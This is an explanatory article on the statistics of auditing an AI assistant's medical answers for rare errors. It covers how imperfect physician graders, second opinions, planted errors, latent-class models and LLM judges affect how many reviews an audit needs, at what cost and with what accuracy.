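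The auditor can still set an upper limit on the error rate without knowing the false-alarm rate. The estimate is highest when f is zero, because every flag is then a real error, so p can't exceed q ÷ s. With a flagged share of 2.68% and a sensitivity of 70%, the error rate is at most 3.8%, apart from sampling error. If sensitivity could be as low as 30%, the limit is 8.9%. An auditor who knows only the graders' minimum sensitivity can certify that an assistant's error rate is within a generous margin, but needs an upper limit on their false-alarm rate to show that the assistant makes any errors.

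### Why agreement looks high when errors are rare

Raw agreement is a poor guide to the quality of grading when errors are rare, but so is kappa. Suppose two physicians with the running example's rates grade the same answers and make their mistakes independently. Both flag an answer with probability

p × s² + (1 − p) × f² = 0.0049 + 0.0004 = 0.53%

Each reviewer flags 2.68% of answers in total, so exactly one of the two flags an answer 4.3% of the time, and they agree on the other 95.7%. If they flagged answers at random at the same rate, they would agree on 94.8%. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.957 − 0.948) ÷ (1 − 0.948), or about 0.18 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

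The same two physicians would have very different scores on a different set of answers:

| Error rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 0 |
| 1% | 95.7% | 0.18 |
| 30% | 84.7% | 0.56 |

Raw agreement is highest when the answers contain no errors and every flag is a false alarm. Kappa triples as the error rate rises from 1% to 30%, even though the physicians grade no better. Careful graders can therefore have a low kappa in an audit of rare errors, and a high kappa on a benchmark full of errors doesn't show how they would perform on live traffic.

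Kappa is also very imprecise when graders flag only a few answers. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two vascular surgeons graded 110 answers that five chatbots gave to patients' questions about blood-vessel disease and surgery. The surgeons agreed on 98.2% of answers on a three-level scale of clinical risk. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.491, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 1.

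These figures are consistent with each surgeon marking down two answers, one of which both marked down. If neither had marked down that shared answer, agreement would still have been 96.4%, but kappa would have been about −0.02. When the same surgeons checked whether answers displayed details such as authorship and sources, their raw agreement was lower (89.1%) but kappa was much higher (0.898), because their scores on that scale varied more.

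After a senior surgeon settled the disagreements, 107 of the 110 answers had no risk signal, three had a low-to-moderate one and none had a high one. Zhong and colleagues caution that such concentrated scores don't establish that the answers were safe. Even if the surgeons never missed a high-risk answer and all 110 answers were unrelated, finding none would leave an upper limit of 2.7% on the rate of high-risk answers. But the answers were related, because all five chatbots answered the same 22 questions.

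Some researchers defend raw agreement. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* compares seven measures in an experiment where the true reliability was known, and raw agreement predicted it best. But a measure can rank sets of ratings well in general and still fail to separate an error rate of 1% from zero, as the figures above show. Auditors should publish how many answers both graders flagged, how many only one flagged, and how many neither flagged. Readers can calculate either measure from these counts and see how few answers it depends on.

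### How unreliable reviewers inflated preventable deaths

Estimates of preventable hospital deaths show how far grading mistakes can distort a rare rate. In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year. In *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested the kind of physician review behind such figures on 111 deaths in US veterans' hospitals. Reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6.0% as probably or definitely preventable. The estimate fell to 0.5% when Hayward and Hofer corrected for inconsistency between reviewers and counted only patients who would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health.

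The fall from 6.0% to 0.5% reflects both the correction for inconsistent reviewers and the exclusion of patients who were about to die anyway. Other evidence suggests that the exclusion explains much of the fall. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a 2020 meta-analysis that estimated 22,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, of which about 7,150 were of patients expected to live more than three months. If the exclusion cut Hayward and Hofer's figure by the same two-thirds, the figure would fall from 6.0% to about 2%, and the correction for inconsistent reviewers would account for the remaining fourfold drop. The veterans may have been sicker than the patients in the meta-analysis, in which case the correction accounts for less.

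Lucian Leape, a co-author of the Institute of Medicine's report, objected to both steps. Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001) quotes him arguing that an error matters even if the patient would soon have died, and complaining that the 0.5% figure relied on reviews of 62 unrepresentative patients. He also suspected that reviewers wanted to show that medicine was safer than people claimed, a bias that correcting for inconsistency would not remove if the reviewers shared it.

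Leape pointed out that the uncorrected 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier Harvard study, and took this as confirmation of the high estimates. But if both studies relied on similarly unreliable reviewers, both figures could be inflated in the same way. Hayward said that many of the "errors" were differences of opinion about difficult decisions in very sick patients. Such differences are also likely to cause false alarms in an audit of medical advice.

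In *Overestimating outcome rates*, Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) used simulations based on published studies of preventable deaths to isolate the statistical problem. When three reviewers judge each case and the majority decides, the estimated rate can be 50% to 100% too high, so a reported rate of 6% could mean a true rate of 3% or 4%. They assumed a reliability of about 0.45 for the average of three reviewers. By the formula given earlier, that implies about 0.21 for a single reviewer, which is within the range of 0.2 to 0.3 that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found in nearly all earlier studies. Hayward and colleagues expect substantial overestimates whenever the true rate is below 20% and reviewers have low to moderate reliability.

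They used a far more reliable measurement for comparison, such as the verdict of 50 reviewers per case. The correction therefore recovers the rate that a very large panel would report, including the mistakes its reviewers share.

Unreliable reviewers can also make a rate look too low. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017), four physicians rated the preventability of each of 480 deaths in Ottawa from 0 to 100. Only 2.6% of the ratings were above 50. The researchers had no gold standard, so they used *latent class analysis*, which assumes that the cases belong to a few hidden groups and uses the pattern of ratings to estimate both the groups and the reviewers' accuracy. It put 8.4% of deaths in a "possibly preventable" group and estimated that the reviewers had a sensitivity of 25% and a false-alarm rate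 of 0.6%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the same result, since (2.66% − 0.6%) ÷ (25% − 0.6%) is 8.4%. The correction tripled the rate because missed cases outnumbered false alarms.

Kobewka and colleagues thought that better care would have prevented only a fraction of the deaths in this group. Even with 1,920 ratings, their 95% interval for the false-alarm rate ran from 0.3% to 45.4%. An audit that used the same method, with no answers known to be correct, could get an interval dozens of times wider than the 0.68 percentage points it needs.

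## Second opinions, adjudication and planted errors

An auditor with 440 reviews available can have one physician read each of 440 answers, or have three physicians read each of about 147. In the running example, the first plan detects the 1% error rate about 20% of the time and the second about 38%. A third plan, which sends an answer to two more physicians only if the first one flags it, detects it 80% of the time. These figures assume that physicians make mistakes independently, which is often untrue.

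### More answers or more graders

If the auditor simply averages all the flags, it is always better to read more answers. With N answers and k graders for each, the sampling variance of the average is:

(variance between answers + variance between graders ÷ k) ÷ N

If N answers each get k reviews, for a fixed total of B = N × k reviews, the variance of the estimate is (k × variance between answers + variance between graders) ÷ B. This is smallest when each answer gets one review (k = 1).

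Research on benchmarks gives similar advice for some purposes. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) simulated comparisons between two models using people's ratings of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. Adding items helped most when models were scored against the majority vote. Adding raters, often to more than ten per item, helped most when the goal was to capture the range of opinion. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used datasets of emotion labels and found that spreading the budget evenly beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested.

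In an audit of rare errors, however, the main problem is false alarms. Averaging three physicians' flags leaves the false-alarm rate at 2%, but requiring two of them to agree cuts it to about 0.1%.

### Three designs for the running example

In a majority vote of three, an answer counts as wrong if at least two physicians flag it. The vote's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are:

- sensitivity: 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%
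- false-alarm rate: 0.02³ + 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 ≈ 0.118%

In the two-step design, one physician reads every answer, and two others read only the flagged ones. An answer counts as wrong if at least one of the two confirms the flag:

- sensitivity: 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) = 63.7%
- false-alarm rate: 0.02 × (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.079%

The table shows what each design needs for 80% power, with at most a 5% risk of reporting a problem with a flawless assistant.

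| Design | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Answers | Reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 70% | 2% | 2,900 | 2,900 | $145,000 |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 0.118% | 475 | 1,425 | $71,250 |
| One grader, two more for flagged answers | 63.7% | 0.079% | 420 | 440 | $22,000 |

The expected counts are now too small for the normal approximation, so the last two rows use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of rare events. In the two-step design, the auditor reports a problem after two or more confirmed flags. If the expected number of confirmed flags is λ, the chance of at least two is 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ). For a flawless assistant, λ = 420 × 0.00079 = 0.33, so the auditor has a 4.5% chance of reporting a problem. For an assistant with a 1% error rate, λ = 3.0 and the chance is 80%. The majority vote requires three flagged answers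 instead of two.

Confirmation takes few extra reviews because so few answers need it. The first physician flags about 11 of the 420 answers, three of them real errors and eight false alarms. Twenty-two more reviews remove nearly all the false alarms and keep about 2.7 of the three errors. By contrast, the majority vote uses most of its extra reviews on answers that nobody would have flagged.

The two-step design also helps when graders are worse than expected. If sensitivity is only 30%, it needs about 4,100 reviews, compared with 16,000 for single grading. If sensitivity is 70% but the false-alarm rate is 5%, it needs about 1,360 instead of 7,200. In the running example, it reduces the number of reviews the assistant needs to pass a 2% margin from 4,040 to about 1,770.

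A stricter version counts an answer as wrong only if all three physicians flag it. This takes about 470 answers and 495 reviews, but one such answer is then enough to report a problem, and the risk of falsely reporting a problem with an assistant that makes no errors falls to 0.4%.

### Contested answers set a floor

Voting removes false alarms only if different physicians raise them on different answers. Suppose instead that 0.5% of correct answers are contested, and that 60% of physicians would wrongly flag each one. If the assistant makes no errors, the designs still flag these shares of its answers:

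| Design | No contested answers | 0.5% contested |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 2.00% | 2.29% |
| Majority of three | 0.12% | 0.44% |
| One grader, two more for flagged answers | 0.08% | 0.33% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 0 | 0.50% |

A very large panel flags every contested answer and no other correct ones, so it reports an error rate of at least 0.5% even for a flawless assistant. The two-step audit of 420 answers would report a problem with this assistant about 40% of the time instead of 4.5%. Even an auditor who knew the exact share of contested answers would need about 1,000 reviews instead of 440 to detect a 1% error rate.

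Calling in a senior expert doesn't necessarily help. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, argue that an adjudicator's label is just one more expert's opinion, because another adjudicator might decide differently. In their analysis of chest X-rays, radiologists matched the majority label 95% of the time when five other radiologists had all agreed, but only 63% when those five had split three to two.

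Evidence can settle a contested answer, but reviewers who look it up may still disagree. Besides the general practitioners, Cecil and Freedman recruited fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence about each disputed section. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on only 67% of sections. The fact-checkers upheld 75% of the first graders' flags, compared with 87% for the physicians. In 18% of the disputed sections, the physicians found an error and the fact-checkers didn't, while the reverse happened in 9%. The physicians may have used clinical knowledge that the fact-checkers lacked, or the first graders' comments may have swayed them.

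If published studies can settle whether an answer is wrong, checking every flag against them can be cheaper than voting. The check removes all false alarms, so the audit needs only the 230 answers calculated earlier, and the first physician would flag about six of them. Even if a specialist charges $500 to check each flag, the total is about $14,600, compared with $22,000 for the two-step design. This is probably the best plan for an auditor who only needs to show that errors exist.

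### Shared blind spots

Physicians can also overlook the same errors. Suppose that 20% of consequential errors involve a recent drug warning that no physician on the panel has read about, and that each physician catches 87.5% of the others. Average sensitivity is still 70%. If misses were independent, a large enough panel would find every error by majority vote. This panel can never find more than 80%, so a 1% error rate would look like 0.8%.

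The two-step design's sensitivity rises here from 64% to 69%, because the errors that one physician notices are the ones that colleagues also notice. But the physicians still miss the invisible errors, and their high agreement gives no sign of this. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes random mistakes, which come from fatigue or haste, from systematic ones, which come from ambiguity in the task and tend to recur across annotators. A second opinion mainly corrects the random kind. An auditor who suspects a blind spot needs a different kind of reviewer, such as a pharmacist who checks every drug against current warnings.

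### When to re-read answers that nobody flagged

Confirmation can only lower sensitivity, because the second and third physicians never see the errors the first one missed. In the running example, the first physician misses 30% of errors and the confirming physicians wrongly dismiss another 6.3%.

Reviewers in hospital studies often re-read a sample of unflagged records. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline, quotes a study in which nurses screened every record for signs of harm and two physicians independently reviewed the records the nurses flagged. Two nurses screened 10% of the records to measure their agreement. In *Adverse events in prehospital emergency care*, ambulance staff reviewed their own organisation's records. Because they might have played down colleagues' mistakes, two other nurses re-reviewed 10% of the records.

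A 10% sample can reveal a careless or lenient reviewer, but it reveals little about rare errors. In the 420-answer audit, about 409 answers go unflagged, and together they contain an average of 1.3 errors. A second physician who re-reads 41 of them has about a 92% chance of finding no errors. Finding ten missed errors this way would take about 4,600 reviews and cost more than $230,000.

Re-reading unflagged answers is therefore a poor way to show that errors exist. It matters more when the auditor wants to certify a low error rate, because missed errors make the rate look lower than it is. If the auditor re-reads a random 10% of the unflagged answers, each error found there should count as ten in the estimated total.

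### Keeping second opinions independent

A physician who knows that a colleague has flagged an answer may look for a reason to agree. If this raises the confirming physicians' false-alarm rate from 2% to 20%, the two-step false-alarm rate rises from 0.08% to 0.72%. A flawless assistant then fails the 420-answer audit about 80% of the time, which is how often the audit should fail an assistant with a 1% error rate.

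The auditor can prevent this by mixing the 11 flagged answers with 22 unflagged ones and not telling the physicians which are which. Having two physicians read each unflagged answer adds 44 reviews and $2,200. Each physician should also record a verdict before seeing anyone's comments.

The same few physicians usually grade the whole audit, so their personal habits matter too. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two models using ratings of social media comments. When their simulation accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Treating every review as independent therefore overstates an audit's power. Sending each flag to two randomly chosen colleagues at least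 prevents one unusually strict physician from deciding many cases.

Extra time is most valuable in the second step. Suppose 40 minutes per answer instead of 20 would raise the first physician's sensitivity from 70% to 90%. The audit would need about 330 reviews instead of 440, but at $100 each they would cost about $33,000. Giving only the confirming physicians an hour per answer would add about $2,200 to the original $22,000. The auditor could then require them to cite a source for each verdict. In Cecil and Freedman's study, physicians indicated in 12% of their judgements that they needed more research to decide.

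### Planted errors and known-correct controls

An auditor can measure physicians' sensitivity by planting errors among the live answers. If the physicians find 35 of 50 planted errors, their estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 81%. This adds only $2,500 in first-step reviews. But adding 50 planted errors to 420 live answers would raise the share of wrong answers from 1% to about 12%, which could make the physicians more alert than usual.

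Known-correct answers measure false alarms in the same way, but the two-step rate is too low to measure with a small sample. To keep the audit's risk of a false positive conclusion to 5%, that rate must be below about 0.085%. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about 3,500 known-correct answers without one confirmed flag. In practice, the auditor has to either assume that false alarms are independent or settle the confirmed flags with evidence.

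Planted errors are useful only if they are about as hard to find as the assistant's own. If physicians catch 70% of planted errors but only 30% of the assistant's own, an auditor who uses the two-step design and corrects for a sensitivity of 63.7% would estimate an error rate of about 0.24% when the true rate is 1%.

Evidence from computer code suggests that planted errors can be harder to find than natural ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule. The inserted bugs were more severe on average than natural bugs that earlier reviewers had caught, and harder for people to find. That comparison leaves out natural bugs that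 nobody had caught, which may be the hardest to find.

In scientific papers, by contrast, planted errors seem easier to find than real ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used a language model to insert contradictions into published AI papers and tested several automated reviewers. The best one found more than 70% of the contradictions in the papers' main claims, but only 26% of the real errors in withdrawn papers, even under lenient scoring. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 inserted contradictions didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, which may have made them easier to notice. However, the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, and some of their retraction notices were too vague to match against a review.

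Detection rates also depend on the type of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5's rate ranged from 22% to 80% across the types planted in astrophysics papers. An auditor who plants only wrong doses could therefore badly misjudge how often physicians notice a missing warning. The planted set should contain omissions and false statements in roughly the proportions found in real answers. Errors from past complaints and audits are a good starting point, but somebody has already noticed those, so specialists should add some that are hard to find. If physicians' sensitivity to the past errors differs greatly from their sensitivity to the specialists' errors, the auditor should calculate the result once with each value.

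### Capture–recapture

When two physicians read the same answers, their findings can also be used to estimate how many errors both of them missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then see how many in a second catch are marked. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

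Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain why one inspector isn't enough. Many defects and a poor inspector can produce the same count as few defects and a good inspector. A second independent inspector makes it possible to estimate both quantities. If the physicians find n₁ and n₂ errors, with m in common, the estimated total is:

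total errors = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose 2,000 answers contain 20 errors, and two physicians each find 14, ten of which are the same. The estimated total number of errors is 14 × 14 ÷ 10 = 19.6. Together the physicians found 18 different errors, so by this estimate they missed about 1.6. Each found ten of the other's 14, so the estimated sensitivity of each physician is 71%.

The estimate is too low if both physicians tend to find the same errors. With the blind spot described above, neither physician can see four of the 20 errors. Each still finds 14 on average, but they have about 12.25 in common, so the estimate is 14 × 14 ÷ 12.25 = 16, which includes only the errors they can see.

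Researchers who use the method to count injuries and diseases have the same difficulty. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that researchers with only two sources can't directly test whether the sources are independent, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources. Adding a third physician can show that the other two find the same errors unusually often, but it can't show that all three share a blind spot.

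False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* lists as a condition that every case in each source must be real. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, each physician would also flag about 40 of the 1,980 sound answers, but they would agree on only about one. The formula would then give 54 × 54 ÷ 10.6, or about 270 errors instead of 20. The auditor therefore has to determine which flags are real errors before applying the formula. The method also needs two full readings of every answer, which cost $200,000 here.

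### Latent-class models

Latent-class models, like the one Kobewka and colleagues applied to hospital deaths, don't need any answers already known to be right or wrong. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It treats whether each answer is right as unknown and gives each grader a separate sensitivity and false-alarm rate. A computer starts with a guess about which answers are wrong, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each grader's accuracy. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer is wrong, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing.

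*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the model's key assumption as *conditional independence*, meaning that once the truth about an answer is fixed, one grader's verdict gives no information about another's. Under this assumption, three graders are just enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three false-alarm rates and the error rate), because their yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. Two graders provide only three numbers for five unknowns. The model also requires the assumption that graders do better than chance, because swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout would fit the verdicts equally well.

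With three graders, the estimate uses every number the verdicts provide, leaving none to test whether the independence assumption holds. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows, for language models used as graders, that without this assumption the verdicts give only a range of possible answers, unless outside evidence about the graders' accuracy narrows it. Planted errors and known-correct controls can provide such evidence.

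Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, applied a latent-class model to ratings from 30 physicians, who each reviewed 319 poor outcomes and judged whether medical care had caused them. Individual physicians' estimated sensitivity ranged from 6% to 93%, and their specificity from 50% to 98%. No characteristic the researchers recorded, including experience, predicted how a physician would rate the cases, so an auditor probably can't choose good graders from their CVs.

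If 14 of the 30 physicians blamed medical care and the other 16 disagreed, the model still put the probability that the 14 were right above 99%. This follows from its estimates that physicians miss many real cases and rarely raise false alarms, but only if all 30 judged independently. If a case was ambiguous in a way that misled half of them, the 14 votes are much weaker evidence.

The model is even less suitable for rare errors. If three physicians each grade 475 answers, 1% of which are wrong, the model has to estimate the physicians' sensitivity from about five wrong answers. It also can't distinguish contested answers from errors, and would classify most contested answers as errors because several physicians flag each one.

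### Reporting a probability of error

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how strong the evidence is. If graders make independent mistakes, the auditor can use an answer's flags and passes to calculate the probability that it is wrong. The starting odds are p ÷ (1 − p). Each flag multiplies them by s ÷ f, and each pass multiplies them by (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f). The table shows the results for three graders who are as accurate as either the running example's physicians or the average physician in Forster and colleagues' study, who had a sensitivity of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 17%.

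| Flags out of three | Running example, 1% of answers wrong | Forster's average physician, 1% wrong | Forster's average physician, 47.6% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.7% | 39% |
| 2 | 79% | 6% | 85% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 35% | 98% |

The last column uses the share of adverse events that Forster and colleagues estimated in their own cases. They concluded that three unanimous reviewers are enough for 95% certainty, but that doesn't hold for rare errors. If only 1% of answers were wrong, an answer flagged by three of the same physicians would be correct about two-thirds of the time.

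Physicians can also rate the probability of an error themselves, so that one who is 40% sure doesn't have to choose between flagging the answer and passing it. The auditor can send every answer rated above, say, 20% for confirmation, and use planted errors and known-correct answers to check whether the ratings are accurate. But the auditor shouldn't estimate the error rate by averaging the ratings. A cautious physician who gives every sound answer a 2% chance of being wrong adds about two percentage points to the average, twice the error rate the audit is trying to detect.

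## Using automated judges to choose what experts read

An automated judge is a language model that grades an assistant's answers for far less than a physician charges. Because the judge makes mistakes, an audit still needs physicians, but they can read fewer answers. In one method, physicians read a random sample, and the auditor uses the judge's grades on many other answers to make the estimated error rate more precise. In the other, physicians read a larger share of the answers that the judge flags than of the rest. If 1% of answers are wrong, and the judge catches half of the errors and flags 2% of correct answers, the first method saves about 9% of the reviews and the second saves about 36%.

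These calculations treat physicians' grades as correct to isolate the judge's contribution. The baseline is therefore the audit of about 1,520 reviews, which costs $76,000 and measures a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point.

### Correcting the judge's average

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the judge's grades on a large number of answers and corrects them using a random sample that physicians also grade:

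estimate = judge's flagged share overall + (physicians' flagged share in the sample − judge's flagged share in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 2.48% of 100,000 answers. In a random sample of 1,000 of the 100,000, the judge flags 25 answers and physicians find 10 errors, so the judge overstates the error rate in that sample by 1.5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 2.48% − 1.5%, or 0.98%.

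This correction removes the judge's bias, but a weak judge also adds noise. If the sample happened to contain 30 flagged answers instead of 25, the estimate would fall to 0.48%, although physicians found the same 10 errors. With this judge, the method needs about 2.5 times as many physician reviews as an audit that ignores the judge altogether. A refinement called PPI++ solves the problem by giving the judge's grades a weight, λ:

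estimate = physicians' flagged share in the sample + λ × (judge's flagged share overall − judge's flagged share in the sample)

The best weight here is about 0.2, because only about a fifth of the flagged answers are wrong. A sample with five extra flagged answers therefore probably contains about one extra error. With 30 flagged answers, the estimate is now 0.90%.

With the best weight and a very large number of judge grades, the number of physician reviews needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the physicians'. Each physician review is then equivalent to 1/(1 − ρ²) reviews in an audit without a judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can achieve a larger reduction when the grades are yes-or-no and physicians read a random sample.

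Having the judge grade more answers brings the saving closer to this limit but never beyond it. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning such an audit. If an audit without a judge would need n* expert reviews, and the judge grades N answers, the number of expert reviews becomes:

n = N × (1 − ρ²) ÷ (N/n* − ρ²)

In Kim's example, the target is the precision of 200 expert reviews used alone, and ρ² is 0.7. If the judge grades 2,000 answers, the audit needs 2,000 × 0.3 ÷ 9.3, or about 65, expert reviews. If the judge grades only 400, the audit needs about 93, and it needs at least 60 however many answers the judge grades. These figures depend heavily on the assumed correlation. If ρ² is actually 0.5, the 65 reviews give only the precision of about 126 expert reviews used alone.

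### Why rare errors reduce the saving

An auditor can calculate ρ² from the error rate p, the judge's sensitivity s and its false-alarm rate f, as Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain. If q is the share of answers that the judge flags, then:

ρ² = p(1 − p) × (s − f)² ÷ [q(1 − q)]

The judge in this example has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It correctly flags 0.50% of all answers and wrongly flags 1.98%, so q is 2.48%. The calculation runs:

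- 0.0099 × 0.48² ≈ 0.00228
- 0.0248 × 0.9752 ≈ 0.0242
- 0.00228 ÷ 0.0242 ≈ 0.094

The judge therefore reduces the number of reviews by only about 9%, from 1,520 to about 1,380, and saves about $7,000, even though its verdicts match the physicians' on 97.5% of answers. A judge that passed every answer would match them on 99% and save nothing.

If 10% of answers were wrong, the same judge would save about 33% of the reviews, but at an error rate of 0.1% it would save about 1%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. In simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 made each expert label as informative as about 1.5 labels without a judge. To reach 0.4 at a 1% error rate, a judge that catches half of the errors would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

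### When a judge can at most double the value of each review

Developers most want cheap grading for their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half of the time, but no more often than the assessed model is, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The judge can then make each expert review worth at most two reviews done without it.

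This limit follows from counting mistakes. If the judge is wrong at least as often as the assistant, its missed errors and false alarms together must be at least as numerous as the assistant's errors. Those errors consist of the ones the judge misses and the ones it catches, so it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches errors. At most half of its flags can therefore be correct. For yes-or-no grades, the squared correlation can also be written as:

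ρ² = (s − f) × (error rate among flagged answers − error rate among unflagged answers)

The first factor can't exceed 1 and the second can't exceed one half. In the running example, the assistant is right 99% of the time and the judge 97.5%, so the limit applies, but each review is worth only 1.10 reviews done without the judge. For a review to be worth nearly two, the judge would have to catch every error and raise no more false alarms than there are errors.

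Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible gain on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they graded each model against the judge's answers instead of the official key. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot replies, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain on MMLU, but it stayed below two when the assessed model was stronger than the judge.

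The models in those experiments are now old, but the limit also applies to newer ones because it depends on how the judge compares with the assessed model. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as judges of one another. They considered a different method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses expert labels only to measure the judge's error rates. On a text benchmark, this method needed fewer expert labels than direct review for only six of the 56 pairings of an assessed model and a judge, and on a benchmark with images it did so for none. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's text answers correctly, but the method would have needed four times as many expert labels as direct review for that pairing.

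Under Choi and colleagues' formula, the judge in the running example would need nine times as many. Their method performs worse than PPI++ partly because it doesn't use the expert labels as direct evidence of the error rate.

### Reading more of what the judge flags

The limit of two assumes that physicians read a random sample of all answers. In *stratified sampling*, the auditor instead divides the answers into groups, or strata, and samples each at its own rate. Here the judge's verdict defines two groups. Physicians read a random sample from each, and the auditor weights the results by the size of the group:

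estimate = flagged share × error rate found in flagged answers + unflagged share × error rate found in unflagged answers

The weights prevent the extra flagged answers from inflating the estimate. To get the most precise estimate from a fixed number of reviews, the auditor should allocate them in proportion to each group's share of all answers multiplied by √(e(1 − e)), where e is the group's error rate. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. It favours groups in which an answer's verdict is hard to predict. In the running example:

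| | Flagged by the judge | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers | 2.48% | 97.52% |
| Error rate | 20.2% | 0.51% |
| Share × √(e(1 − e)) | 0.0099 | 0.0696 |
| Reviews | 122 | 852 |
| Errors found, on average | 25 | 4 |
| Share of the remaining variance | 12.5% | 87.5% |

The audit needs 974 reviews and costs about $48,700, which is 36% less than random sampling. Flagged answers receive five times their proportional share of reviews, but most reviews still go to unflagged answers. Physicians find only about four errors among the unflagged answers, but each raises the estimated error rate by 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.02 for an error in a flagged answer. If they found two instead of four, the estimate would fall by about a quarter.

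The next table shows how much several judges would save at a 1% error rate.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Agreement with physicians | Saved by correcting the average | Saved by oversampling flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 97.3% | 2% | 14% |
| 50% | 2% | 97.5% | 9% | 36% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 99.0% | 25% | 43% |
| 77.5% | 22.5% | 77.5% | 2% | 30% |
| 90% | 2% | 97.9% | 27% | 80% |

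The fourth judge has the lowest agreement and is nearly useless for correcting an average, but it still saves 30% through oversampling because it narrows down where most errors are. The 80% in the last row is too optimistic in practice. That audit would include only about 213 unflagged answers, and physicians would usually find no errors in them. By the exact formula for clean records, the error rate among unflagged answers could still be as high as 1.4%.

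Oversampling is especially useful for showing that errors exist. In the running example, about one in five flagged answers is wrong, so reading eight of them gives a better than 80% chance of finding an error. A random sample would need 161 reviews to reach 80%.

### Choosing the split without knowing the error rates

An auditor can't calculate the ideal split in advance because it depends on the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes Neyman allocation as generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models for this reason. In the running example, however, an approximate split works well. Giving flagged answers anywhere from 5% to 25% of the reviews saves at least 28%.

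Splitting the reviews equally between flagged and unflagged answers would lose the entire saving, because physicians would read too few unflagged answers. If the judge's sensitivity were only 10%, an equal split would need 77% more reviews than random sampling, while giving one-eighth of the reviews to flagged answers would need 2% more.

Choi and colleagues observed a similar effect when they grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the confidence it reported. With 200 expert labels, the typical error in the estimate of the model's accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group received the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when the labels were proportional to group size. The usual formula gives about 2.8 points for a simple random sample of the same size.

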